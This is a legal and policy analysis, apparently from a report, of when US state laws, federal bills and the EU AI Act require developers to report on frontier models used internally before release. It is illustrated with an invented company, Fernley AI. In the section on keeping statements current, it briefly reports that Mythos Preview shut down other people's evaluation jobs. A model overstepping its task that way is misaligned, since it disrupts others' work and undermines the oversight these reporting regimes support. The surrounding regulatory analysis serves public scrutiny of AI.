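Under SB 1047, if a model is in internal use for *G* days before release, the statement would be due *G* − 30 days before release. If *G* is less than 30, the statement could arrive after release.

In the longest case that Delaney and colleagues mention, OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it in March 2023. Counting from the start of that period, the deadline would have been about five months before release. But the period included safety testing, which would have been exempt, as well as internal use. GPT-4 was also probably too small to be a covered model.

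For GPT-5, the only published figure is the three weeks of access that METR, the outside evaluator, had before release. If OpenAI's staff first used the model for real work on the day METR got access, the statement would have been due nine days after the launch, though they may well have started earlier. Delaney and colleagues present the two cases as a sign that internal-only periods have become shorter, but six months of use and testing inside a company can't be compared with three weeks of testing by an outsider. Mythos Preview's six weeks don't show whether these periods have become shorter either.

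If a company releases a model less than 30 days after first using it internally, the 30-day rule may give the authority no warning before release. For example, a company could start using a model on May 10, release it on June 1 and file on June 9. Making the statement due 30 days after first use or on the day of release, whichever comes first, would fix this.

### The annual statement

SB 1047 required a new statement every year after the first, but only while the model, or a derivative under the developer's control, was in commercial or public use or available for such use. If Fernley AI, the invented company, sold access to Fernley-2 from June, it would file every year until it withdrew the model. If it never released Fernley-2, it would file once, in March, and might never have to file again, even if its engineers relied heavily on the model.

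That reading can be disputed, because the annual clause covers a model that remains "in" commercial use as well as one that remains available for it, and a company that uses a model to write its products is arguably using it commercially. But the bill has separate wording for internal use, based on the exempt purposes, and the annual clause omits it. The word "in" may only cover models that the developer has stopped offering to new customers but existing customers still use.

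The developer of an internal model would still have had to send the Attorney General a redacted copy of an auditor's report each year, because the bill's annual audit requirement did not depend on commercial or public use. A developer that materially changed its safety protocol also had to send the new version within 30 days. These documents would show whether the company was following its rules, but neither had to include an assessment of the model's current capabilities.

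Open weights create the opposite problem. Suppose Fernley publishes Fernley-2's weights and takes down the download page a year later. Thousands of copies may still be running on other people's computers, but Fernley doesn't control them. On the most natural reading, Fernley would no longer have to make annual statements, even though the public would still be exposed to the model.

The bill also doesn't specify when the year begins. If it runs from the first statement, a developer that files on March 26, 2026 must file again by March 26, 2027. If "annually" means once in each calendar year, the developer could file its next statement as late as December 31, 2027, a gap of 21 months.

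### Would a filing at internal use cover the release?

SB 1047 did not require a separate statement for a derivative if the developer had already filed one for the original model, so the statement Fernley files in March probably also covers the copies its customers use from June.

This would not make the words about release entirely pointless, because release would still trigger the statement for a company that launches a model before using it internally, or on the same day.

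Fernley might also serve its customers from the same weights that its engineers use, without making a copy. The June release would then be of the original model, which the exception for derivatives doesn't mention. This arrangement is unlikely in practice, and a court would be reluctant to let the duty depend on which server a customer reached.

The more serious objection is that requiring no filing at release seems at odds with the bill's purpose, since release is when the number of people who could misuse a model rises most. But the bill's other duties, including the ban on unreasonable risk, still applied to the release. The March statement also had to assess the harms that derivatives "may reasonably cause", so Fernley should already have considered the product it planned to sell in June.

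The reading is therefore probably correct, which is a weakness of the clause. In March, Fernley can only predict how well its filter will work once the public is using the model. If the prediction turns out wrong in June, the bill doesn't require Fernley to correct it before the next annual statement, unless something happens that counts as a safety incident.

A developer would have to file a new first statement only if it created a new covered model. Fine-tuning would create one only if it passed both of the bill's thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. If Fernley fine-tuned Fernley-2 with 4 × 10^25 operations for $20 million, it would have to file again. If it used 2 × 10^25 operations for $12 million, it would not, because the result would be only a derivative.

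Changes other than fine-tuning never created a new covered model, however dangerous they were. The California Legislature classed giving a model new tools and removing its safeguards as "post-training modification", and a copy modified in either way was a derivative.

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Under SB 1047, one statement would probably have covered both. That is reasonable if the statement discusses the model without its safeguards. It would be much less reasonable if a company filed a statement that covered only the version with safeguards, then lifted them six months later.

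In September the company released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same way, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The need for a new statement would have depended on whether Anthropic trained a new model or fine-tuned the old one, and on how much computing power it used, not on the new version number.

### Change without a launch day

A developer can also split a large change into small ones. Suppose that Fernley fine-tunes Fernley-2 five times, each time using 10^25 operations and spending $4 million. No single round reaches the threshold, but together they come to 5 × 10^25 operations and $20 million. The bill doesn't specify whether to add the rounds together. Many companies would improve a model this way because it works, so Fernley may not be trying to avoid the law.

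Kwon and Casper regard this kind of change as the second of three gaps in how regulation handles internal use. A public model has distinct versions because customers want a product that stays the same for a while, but a company's own engineers can put up with daily changes. They may fine-tune a model on the company's code, connect it to other models, or split it into variants that develop separately. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January and changes it every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change looked important enough to report.

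Under SB 1047, a single non-exempt task starts the 30 days for the first statement, so the lack of a launch day is less of a problem than under a law that counts from "deployment" or "extensive" use. But the statement may come very early. If one engineer uses Fernley-2 to fix a bug in March, the statement will describe a model with almost no role in the company. If Fernley never releases the model, no further statement is due as that role grows.

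### Proposals for keeping the statement current

Delaney and colleagues would tie new reports to the developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using the model is acceptably safe. The developer asks three questions:

1. **Does the model pose a higher risk than anything the company has released?** It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been through a new kind of training that makes its goals harder to check. Adding one tool or fixing a bug doesn't count.
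2. **Does the previous safety case still hold?** If it has largely failed, or there never was one, the developer sends a full report within 14 days. If only part has failed, an update on that part is enough. A serious and unforeseen incident also calls for a new safety case.
3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the developer reports anyway, though it can mostly repeat itself if little has changed.

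Under this rule, a report on Mythos Preview would have been due by March 10, counting from February 24. The shutdown of other people's evaluation jobs might then have required an update within two weeks, because it had not been predicted in the 24-hour review.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They would count new uses in sensitive work, such as producing training data, as significant changes even if the developer thinks its existing safety case covers them. Their proposal goes further than Delaney and colleagues' and would require a report when Fernley-2 moved from fixing bugs to training its successor.

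For Mythos Preview, a 90-day period starting at first use would have ended on May 25, which was 48 days after the announcement. Reports on significant changes are due sooner, but Charnock and colleagues admit that such changes may be frequent and that companies might rush the reports or do them badly.

Small changes are easier to handle if the developer compares the model with the one in its last report rather than with last week's version. Suppose a company must report any 10% improvement on a set of coding tasks, and its model gets 2% better every week. A week-to-week comparison would never show a 10% gain, but the model would pass 10% over the last report in the fifth week and be 180% better after a year without a report. Delaney and colleagues take this approach by asking whether the risk has risen since the previous report.

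Most of these proposals leave the developer to decide when a change is large enough. The state laws that require disclosures about a "substantially modified" model do the same, and the EU rules on updating a Model Report largely do too. Kwon and Casper suggest limiting this discretion by listing events that always trigger a new assessment, such as particular test results, use for certain tasks, or a pattern of incidents. Companies might then train their models to score just below the listed thresholds, and the lists would need regular revision. Kwon and Casper also suggest that companies keep a continuous record of changes for regulators to inspect. Nobody would then have to decide when to file, but regulators would need inspectors who can understand the record.

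Legislators could have improved SB 1047's clause without adopting any of these schemes in full. Its largest gap is at release, and a short signed update that day would have filled it. Fernley's update would cover how many customers were about to get access, how the filter had performed since March, and whether the chief technology officer still stood by the earlier assessment. For a model that stays inside the company, the same kind of update every 90 days would be more useful than an annual statement that might never fall due.

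## How do California, New York and Illinois define the event?

SB 1047 tied its compliance statement to a model's first use, whether that was internal use or release, so releasing a model already in internal use would have triggered no new statement. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that treat the two events separately. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the day of release. Starting to use a model internally triggers no filing, but large developers must regularly send a state office a confidential summary about internal use.

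### California's two documents

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. SB 53 turns their recommendations into law. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", because it relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026.

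Most of the difference comes from the definition of "deploy". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Making it available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model doesn't count. A company's own staff are not third parties, so they could use a model for years without the company deploying it.

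This definition covers more releases than SB 1047's, which was limited to commercial, public or foreseeably public use. Making the model available to one outsider is now enough. Giving two or three trusted chemists free, private access was a doubtful case under SB 1047, but now counts as deploying unless the access is mainly for testing. The testing exception is also looser than SB 1047's. Partners given early access mainly to look for faults can also do some real work with the model without the developer having to publish anything.

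SB 53 doesn't define "third party". Suppose that Fernley AI, the invented company, belonged to a group whose other companies employed 80,000 people. Fernley could argue that those companies are not third parties and let their employees use Fernley-2 without a transparency report. A court might well reject this argument, since each company is a separate legal person. The act does define an "affiliate" as a company under common control with another, but it uses the term to add up a group's revenue, not to determine who is a third party.

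A frontier developer must publish the transparency report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Every report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These required items do not include information about how dangerous the model is.

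Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their safety framework. The framework is a plan for managing catastrophic risk that they must publish and obey. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

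A developer can include all this information in a system card, so companies that already published system cards needed no new document. The developer may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years.

Only large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The act doesn't list required contents, so a summary need not name the models, give the date staff started using them, or describe the safeguards on the internal versions. The public can't obtain the summary through a records request.

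Neither document is a compliance statement like SB 1047's, because no officer has to sign either one or explain how the company checked its compliance. SB 53 does forbid the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

Fernley's staff start using Fernley-2 on March 1, and its customers start on June 1. Suppose that Fernley has $800 million in revenue and that its summaries are due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have received a signed statement about Fernley-2 by March 31. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services might receive an unsigned summary on April 15 covering all of Fernley's internal models. Fernley would then publish a transparency report by June 1, with up-to-date information on the product that customers were about to use. SB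 1047 did not require anything at that point.

If Fernley had only $300 million in revenue, it wouldn't owe a summary, and its June report could leave out the alarming biology tests. Revenue is a poor guide because a company can spend billions on training before it sells much, and a company that keeps its best model for its own research earns nothing from selling access to it.

### "Extensively", "any" and "substantially modified"

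SB 53's closest equivalent to SB 1047's first-use trigger is one of its requirements for frameworks. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The decision leads to an internal review, not a filing, and the act doesn't define "extensively".

"Extensive" use could be measured by the number of users, the hours of use, the computing power, or the importance of the work. If 300 engineers fix bugs with Fernley-2, its use is extensive by headcount. If three researchers use 2,000 copies of it to design its successor's training, its use is tiny by headcount but huge by computing power, and probably more dangerous. Use also tends to grow gradually, so a company may never make a single decision to use the model extensively.

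A developer can define "extensively" in its own framework, which it then has to follow. SB 53 does not require any office to approve the framework, so the developer could choose a narrow definition such as "more than half of all staff". That would do limited damage, because the word only limits which internal uses need a review beforehand. A separate item in the list requires the framework to cover how the developer assesses and manages risks from internal use of any extent.

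The word "any" in "any assessment" causes a different problem, because it can mean either that the developer must summarise every assessment it makes or that it must summarise an assessment only if there is one. On the second reading, a developer that made no assessment in a quarter has nothing to send. Lawyers don't always mention this possibility. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), for example, describes a duty to report a risk assessment every three months.

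The framework partly supports that stronger reading. A large developer must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use and then do what it described, so it can't refuse to make assessments, but it can decide how often to make them. If Fernley committed in its framework to one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly dates could pass without a summary, and the Office of Emergency Services couldn't tell whether Fernley had nothing to report or had missed a filing. A one-line notice that there was nothing to report would easily fix this.

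The developer also chooses the schedule, and the act gives the office no express power to reject an unreasonable one. A summary every six months may be reasonable for a company whose internal models rarely change, but it is hard to defend for one that updates them daily.

The term "substantially modified" matters most after a model's release, because it determines when the developer must publish a new transparency report. SB 53 doesn't define the term and leaves the decision to the developer, whose framework must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough. Smaller frontier developers must also publish new reports on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what test they apply. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act also doesn't define a "material modification" of the framework, which a developer must publish within 30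 days, with a justification.

SB 1047's numerical thresholds for fine-tuning would have been easier to check than SB 53's vague reference to substantial modification, but they missed changes such as removing a safeguard. A developer or a court could reasonably treat such a change as a substantial modification under SB 53.

Below the threshold, SB 53 also makes it harder to split a large change into small ones, because the count of 10^26 operations includes the original training and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then improved in three rounds of 10^25 each has used 1.1 × 10^26, so it becomes a frontier model in the third round. Once a model is above the threshold, whether its next version needs a new report depends only on whether the model was "substantially" modified.

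California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders could verify the definitions. This requirement does not cover "deploy", "extensively" or "substantially modified", so those words are unlikely to become clearer by themselves.

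### New York's first version counted internal use

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to one or more third parties. A developer's own use therefore counted as deploying, except for training or developing the model, evaluating it "or other frontier models", or complying with federal or state law. These exceptions were much like SB 1047's exempt purposes.

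Under SB 1047, the words "or other frontier models" would have let a company use an unreleased model to grade its successor without that use counting as deployment. Using the model to write code or produce training data for the successor would still have counted, because the exception for training covered only training the model in use. The text had no word like "exclusively" or "primary", so it is unclear whether a use with two purposes would have counted as deployment.

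The filing was also due earlier than in SB 1047. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to publish its safety and security protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, with redactions where necessary. The protocol described the developer's plans, though, and the developer only had to record and keep the test results for the actual model. If an existing protocol already covered the next model, the developer could also argue that it had nothing new to send. New York might therefore have had the protocol without being told that a particular model was about to be used.

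This version defined large developers by their spending rather than their revenue. The term covered anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such training, so a research company without customers would have qualified. The text also covered some smaller models, if a developer had used a frontier model to train them and spent more than $5 million on computing power.

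Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The amendment passed the second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

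Under its original wording, the act took effect 90 days after it became law. Counted from Hochul's signature in December, that was March 19, eight days before she signed the amendment. If that count is right, New York had a first-use trigger in force for about a week, too short a time to show how it worked in practice.

The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole text and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53. The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines "deploy" as California does, including the exception for making a model available primarily to develop or evaluate it. The transparency report has the same contents as California's, and the framework provisions also use "extensively" without defining it.

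The internal-use summary differs usefully in that it goes to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and a developer needs that office's agreement to report on anything other than a three-month schedule. The office can therefore refuse a proposal to report once a year. It may also consider additional reporting requirements in its regulations, so it could arguably require a notice of first internal use, or at least a notice when a developer has nothing to report, without new legislation.

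Other parts of the amendment do less to cover internal use. The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If Fernley trained Fernley-2 in California and only its Californian staff used it, New York's law wouldn't cover the model until its release, so Fernley wouldn't have to give New York a summary before then. New York also requires large developers to register if they merely "operate" a frontier model in the state, but the registration form identifies the company and its owners, not the model.

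The confidentiality clause also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports on internal use made under section 1421 from public disclosure, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The act elsewhere requires the office to let developers submit the summaries confidentially, so a court would probably overlook the mistake.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Under the act, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security is the responsible agency. Large developers must send it regular summaries of their risk assessments of internal use, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes a transparency report that, as in the other two states, is due before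 a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an intermediate text that incorporated the amendments so far, again defined "deploy" in terms of third-party access. It added "researching" to the exception, so the exception covered making a model available mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model." This would help a university team that wants to study how a model works inside, since the team might not be developing or testing anything. The research has to be about the model, so giving chemists access to study molecules with it would still be a release.

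Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state disclosure and whistleblower duties apply from January 1, 2027, and the framework and annual audit duties from January 1, 2028. The one-year delay to the framework matters less than it appears to, because the same large companies already need a framework in California and are unlikely to write a weaker one for Illinois.

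California, New York and Illinois define a release in nearly the same way, although CSIS finds that US states still disagree on key definitions and questions of scope, as many state bills do. The three laws differ more on internal use, including who receives the summary, on what schedule, and how much power the state has over that schedule. Developers will probably write one summary for all three offices, and because New York must agree to the schedule, that schedule could in effect apply in California as well.

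### Proposals in Congress

The federal bills also focus mainly on release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, defines "deploy" by whether a system leaves the developer's custody. Even extensive use by the developer's staff does not meet that test.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026 text) borrows heavily from SB 53. It again defines "deploy" as giving a third party access, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. The bill differs from the state laws on both of the weak words.

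The bill drops the word "extensively", so a company could no longer avoid the review by calling its use limited. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessment and safeguards to decide "whether to internally utilize such model". But this clause exempts no purposes, so it brings back a problem from SB 1047's June text, which required a developer to assess a model before using it at all, even though assessing a model requires using it. The problem is milder here because the bill only requires a description of the process, and a company could sensibly write that testing comes first.

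The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. These are good examples because each can increase the danger while the model itself stays the same. The definition handles the opposite case badly. If a developer retrains a model to be much better at biology but offers it to customers exactly as before, the definition arguably doesn't cover the change, because deployment stays the same. It also can't apply to a model that only staff use. The definition is somewhat circular too, since a developer has to know whether a change calls for a new assessment before it knows whether the change is substantial.

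A Commerce Department official would have 180 days after the law's enactment to set criteria for such modifications. The developer would still apply the criteria but would no longer write them, which is a clear improvement on SB 53.

The bill defines large developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The lower revenue figure would bring in some companies that SB 53 treats as small, but a company with no revenue would fall outside however much it had spent. A developer would have to publish its first framework within a year of the law's enactment or within 90 days of becoming large, whichever is later. The event for that document is therefore a change in the company, not the first use of a model.

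The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act also closely follows the three state laws. The federal proposals are not in force. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* says that several bipartisan proposals in Congress would create mandatory duties but had not become law by late November 2026.

### The first year of filings in California

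Only California's law was in force in 2026, so any experience with these documents comes from there. Anyone can read the transparency reports, but the summaries are confidential, and SB 53 doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to publish even how many it has received. The office's first annual report, due by January 1, 2027, covers critical safety incidents, not the summaries. New York's office will have more freedom, because its annual reports, which start in 2028, may include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety.

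Two long studies of the law appeared in the autumn. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) also supports the law, but treats it as a first step that depends on how California carries it out. It lists choices that will shape the law, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how the state should sort through incident information. It also argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

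These choices were still open to argument in November, almost a year after the system took effect, which suggests that it was at an early stage. The Carnegie authors know the institutions well, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

Two of the year's releases show how the definition of "deploy" works. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3. Those organisations were third parties, so the transparency report was due by that day, not when ordinary subscribers got access. Claude Mythos Preview is less clear because it had outside pilot users. If they were mainly doing their own work, SB 53 required a report when they got access, but if they were mainly testing, it required nothing before the announcement on April 7. The answer depends on why Anthropic gave them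 access, which an outsider can't easily check.

SB 53 also requires no public report on some models for which SB 1047 probably required a statement. One is OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model. OpenAI published 722 of the model's manuscripts but did not give outsiders access to the model itself, so it did not deploy the model. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra likewise needs no transparency report unless outsiders get access to it. If OpenAI's engineers use either model for their work, the state might learn of it from an internal-use summary, but only if OpenAI has assessed the risks of that use and names the model.

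Some developers have adapted to the state laws before they had to. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework designed to match all three laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The workload is still small because only a handful of models are above 10^26 operations, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Offices that can read every document closely now may not be able to in four years.

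Newsom had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). On November 18, 2026, he released recommendations that go much further. They would require independent safety testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, expand incident reporting, and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. They would cover the stages at which most of the known incidents of 2026 happened, which neither a release trigger nor a summary of internal use does.

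### The documents compared

The table includes New York's June 2025 text, which has since been replaced, for comparison. It also lists critical safety incident reports, the only documents in the current state laws that a particular event can trigger while a model is still inside the company. California and New York require the reporting form to include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

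| Law | Event | Document | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Transparency report | Public | Before or at release |
| SB 53 | None; recurring date | Internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule chosen by the developer |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
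| RAISE, June 2025 text (New York) | First use outside the exceptions | Redacted safety protocol | Public, Attorney General and homeland security division | Before first use |
| RAISE, as amended | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Transparency report | Public | Before or at release |
| RAISE, as amended | None; recurring date | Internal-use summary | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts |
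| RAISE, as amended | Critical safety incident | Incident report | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Transparency report | Public | Before release |
| SB 315 | None; recurring date | Internal-use summary | Emergency management agency | At regular intervals |
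| SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Incident report | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developer becomes large | Safety framework | Public | One year after enactment or 90 days after the event, whichever is later |

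## When does internal use count under EU law?

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report on internal use. The European Union's 2024 AI Act doesn't make clear whether it applies to a model that only the developer's own staff use. The answer depends on whether "placing on the market" and "putting into service", two terms from EU product safety law, require a customer.

### Two events, only one of which applies to models

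A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the Union, for distribution or use, "in the course of a commercial activity". The supply can be free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples, including offering access through an API, uploading the weights for download, and building the model into a phone app.

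"Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union". A bank that builds a system to judge loan applications and runs it only in its own branches has put it into service, even though the system is not for sale. If the term applied to frontier models, a developer would find it hard to argue that the Act doesn't cover internal use.

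The term "putting into service" applies only to AI systems. A system is a model together with whatever makes it usable, such as an interface and access to files. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. The duties to assess a powerful model's risks and to report serious incidents concern the model. If the invented company Fernley AI lets its engineers use Fernley-2 in March and sells access from June, then on a quick reading of Article 2 those duties seem to begin in June.

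### How an internal tool can put its model on the market

Recital 97 may bring the date forward. Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before a law's articles. According to this one, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and then markets the system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, applies this to unreleased models. For Fernley, the argument has three steps:

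1. Fernley builds Fernley-2 into a coding agent. The European Commission's service desk for the Act explains that an agent will typically be a system, because it usually has some form of interface.
2. Fernley gives the agent to engineers in its Dublin office. It has now supplied a system for its own use in the Union, which is putting into service.
3. Under recital 97, Fernley-2 counts as being on the market from that day, three months before the first sale.

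This argument would apply to all but a few useful internal models. As Pistillo points out, a model can do little inside a company without the computing power, information and permissions it gets as part of a system.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, which stretches the meaning of "commercial activity". EU guidance on product rules describes this as providing goods in a business context, and a 2023 regulation on deforestation includes goods for use in a trader's own business. On that basis, Fernley would place its model on the market just by letting its staff work with it. Pistillo doubts this reading because it would remove most of the difference between the two events. His doubt seems justified, since the legislature would have had little need for two terms if they meant nearly the same thing.

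The three-step argument is vulnerable because it depends on a recital. Under the EU case law that Pistillo cites, a recital can help explain an article but can't depart from it. He uses this rule himself to reject a generous reading of recital 109, on research. An opponent could apply the same rule to recital 97, arguing that Article 2 omits "putting into service" for models and a recital can't add it. A defender could reply that recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

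### The exception for purely internal processes

Recital 97 also exempts developers from their duties for a model when they use it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights.

If Fernley used its model only to summarise the minutes of staff meetings, the exception would normally apply. It would not apply if the model screened job applicants in Dublin, because that affects their rights, or if it ran part of the service that customers pay for. Writing code for the product is a harder case, because it depends on how much the model writes. Fernley can fairly say that its engineers could manage without the model while it only fixes the occasional bug, but that becomes implausible once it writes most of the code. Training a successor is harder still, because the successor isn't yet a product, but a company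 that sells models would struggle to argue that making the next one is inessential to its business.

The European Commission treats internal use that falls outside the exception as placing the model on the market. Its guidelines give the example of using a model for essential internal processes, or for processes that affect people's rights in the Union, and its *General FAQ* says the same. The example doesn't require the developer to build the model into a system first, so on the Commission's reading Fernley couldn't avoid the duties by arguing that its engineers use the bare model.

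In an earlier set of questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission included a third condition for the exception, which it also attributed to recital 97, that the model must not pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Every frontier model covered by those laws would therefore normally be outside the exception, even if staff used it only to summarise minutes.

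The 2025 guidelines don't repeat the third condition in their example of internal processes, but they don't withdraw it either. If the condition still applies, nobody has to decide which of Fernley's internal processes are essential; otherwise, the whole case could depend on that question.

The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models and bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignored them would be relying on winning in court.

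### Staff and results outside Europe

"Own use" counts as putting into service only if it happens in the Union. If Fernley kept Fernley-2 for its Californian engineers and gave the Dublin office an older model, the three-step argument would fail at the second step. At least a company with few European staff could easily avoid the duties this way.

Another part of Article 2 may limit the loophole, because it extends the Act to providers and users of systems outside the EU if people in the EU use a system's output. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company uses an internal system to automate AI research and shares the results with its European staff. The mathematical papers that OpenAI produced with an unreleased model might be another example, since mathematicians in Europe can read and build on them.

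This extension covers systems but does not mention models. Recital 97 requires the system to be put into service, and using a system's results in Dublin is not obviously the same as putting it into service there. Even if the Act applied to Fernley's Californian agent, it would be doubtful whether Fernley had to file anything about the model inside it. Pistillo also notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear.

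### Do the exclusions cover AI research?

Companies use their best internal models heavily for AI research, so the Act's two research exclusions could greatly affect whether internal use counts. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service.

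Using a model to speed up a company's own commercial research fits poorly within Article 2(6)'s exemption for scientific research. A model that Fernley plans to sell, or also uses to write product code, has more than one purpose. A general-purpose model probably isn't "specifically developed" for science either. Recital 25 states that other systems used for research remain subject to the Act, and it treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research.

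The Act defines neither kind of research. Pistillo looks for help in REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes developing a product and scaling up its manufacture. Applied to AI, this gives two tests:

- **Scale.** Training a small model in a sealed environment to study how deception arises looks like laboratory work. Running thousands of agents on a company's main research systems doesn't.
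- **Purpose.** Reverse-engineering a model to understand its calculations is usually science. Getting more work out of the company's chips, or finding a better way to train its next model, is product research.

Neither test is fully reliable. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific, and the EU's data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product two years later. Still, a company that uses a model to build a better commercial model is fairly clearly doing product research.

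A company might try to get around this by building a special research system from a general-purpose model. Because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", it could argue that the system is exempt even if the model isn't. Pistillo leaves this open. The system's only purpose would still have to be science, so the argument wouldn't cover research aimed at the next product.

Article 2(8) looks more promising for developers, since work on Fernley-3 is certainly development before release. But if Fernley-2 does that work, the exclusion covers only the work done on Fernley-3, not the use of Fernley-2, which is already deployed as a tool. Pistillo argues essentially this, saying that Article 2(8) concerns what happens to a model before its own deployment, not what the model later produces. The stronger reading of SB 1047's training exemption makes the same distinction.

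The boundary is less clear when staff start using an unfinished model. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it gave staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" late in the model's training. The evaluation falls under Article 2(8), but the Act doesn't specify how much real work staff can do with a model before that use counts as putting the system into service.

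### The case for a narrower reading

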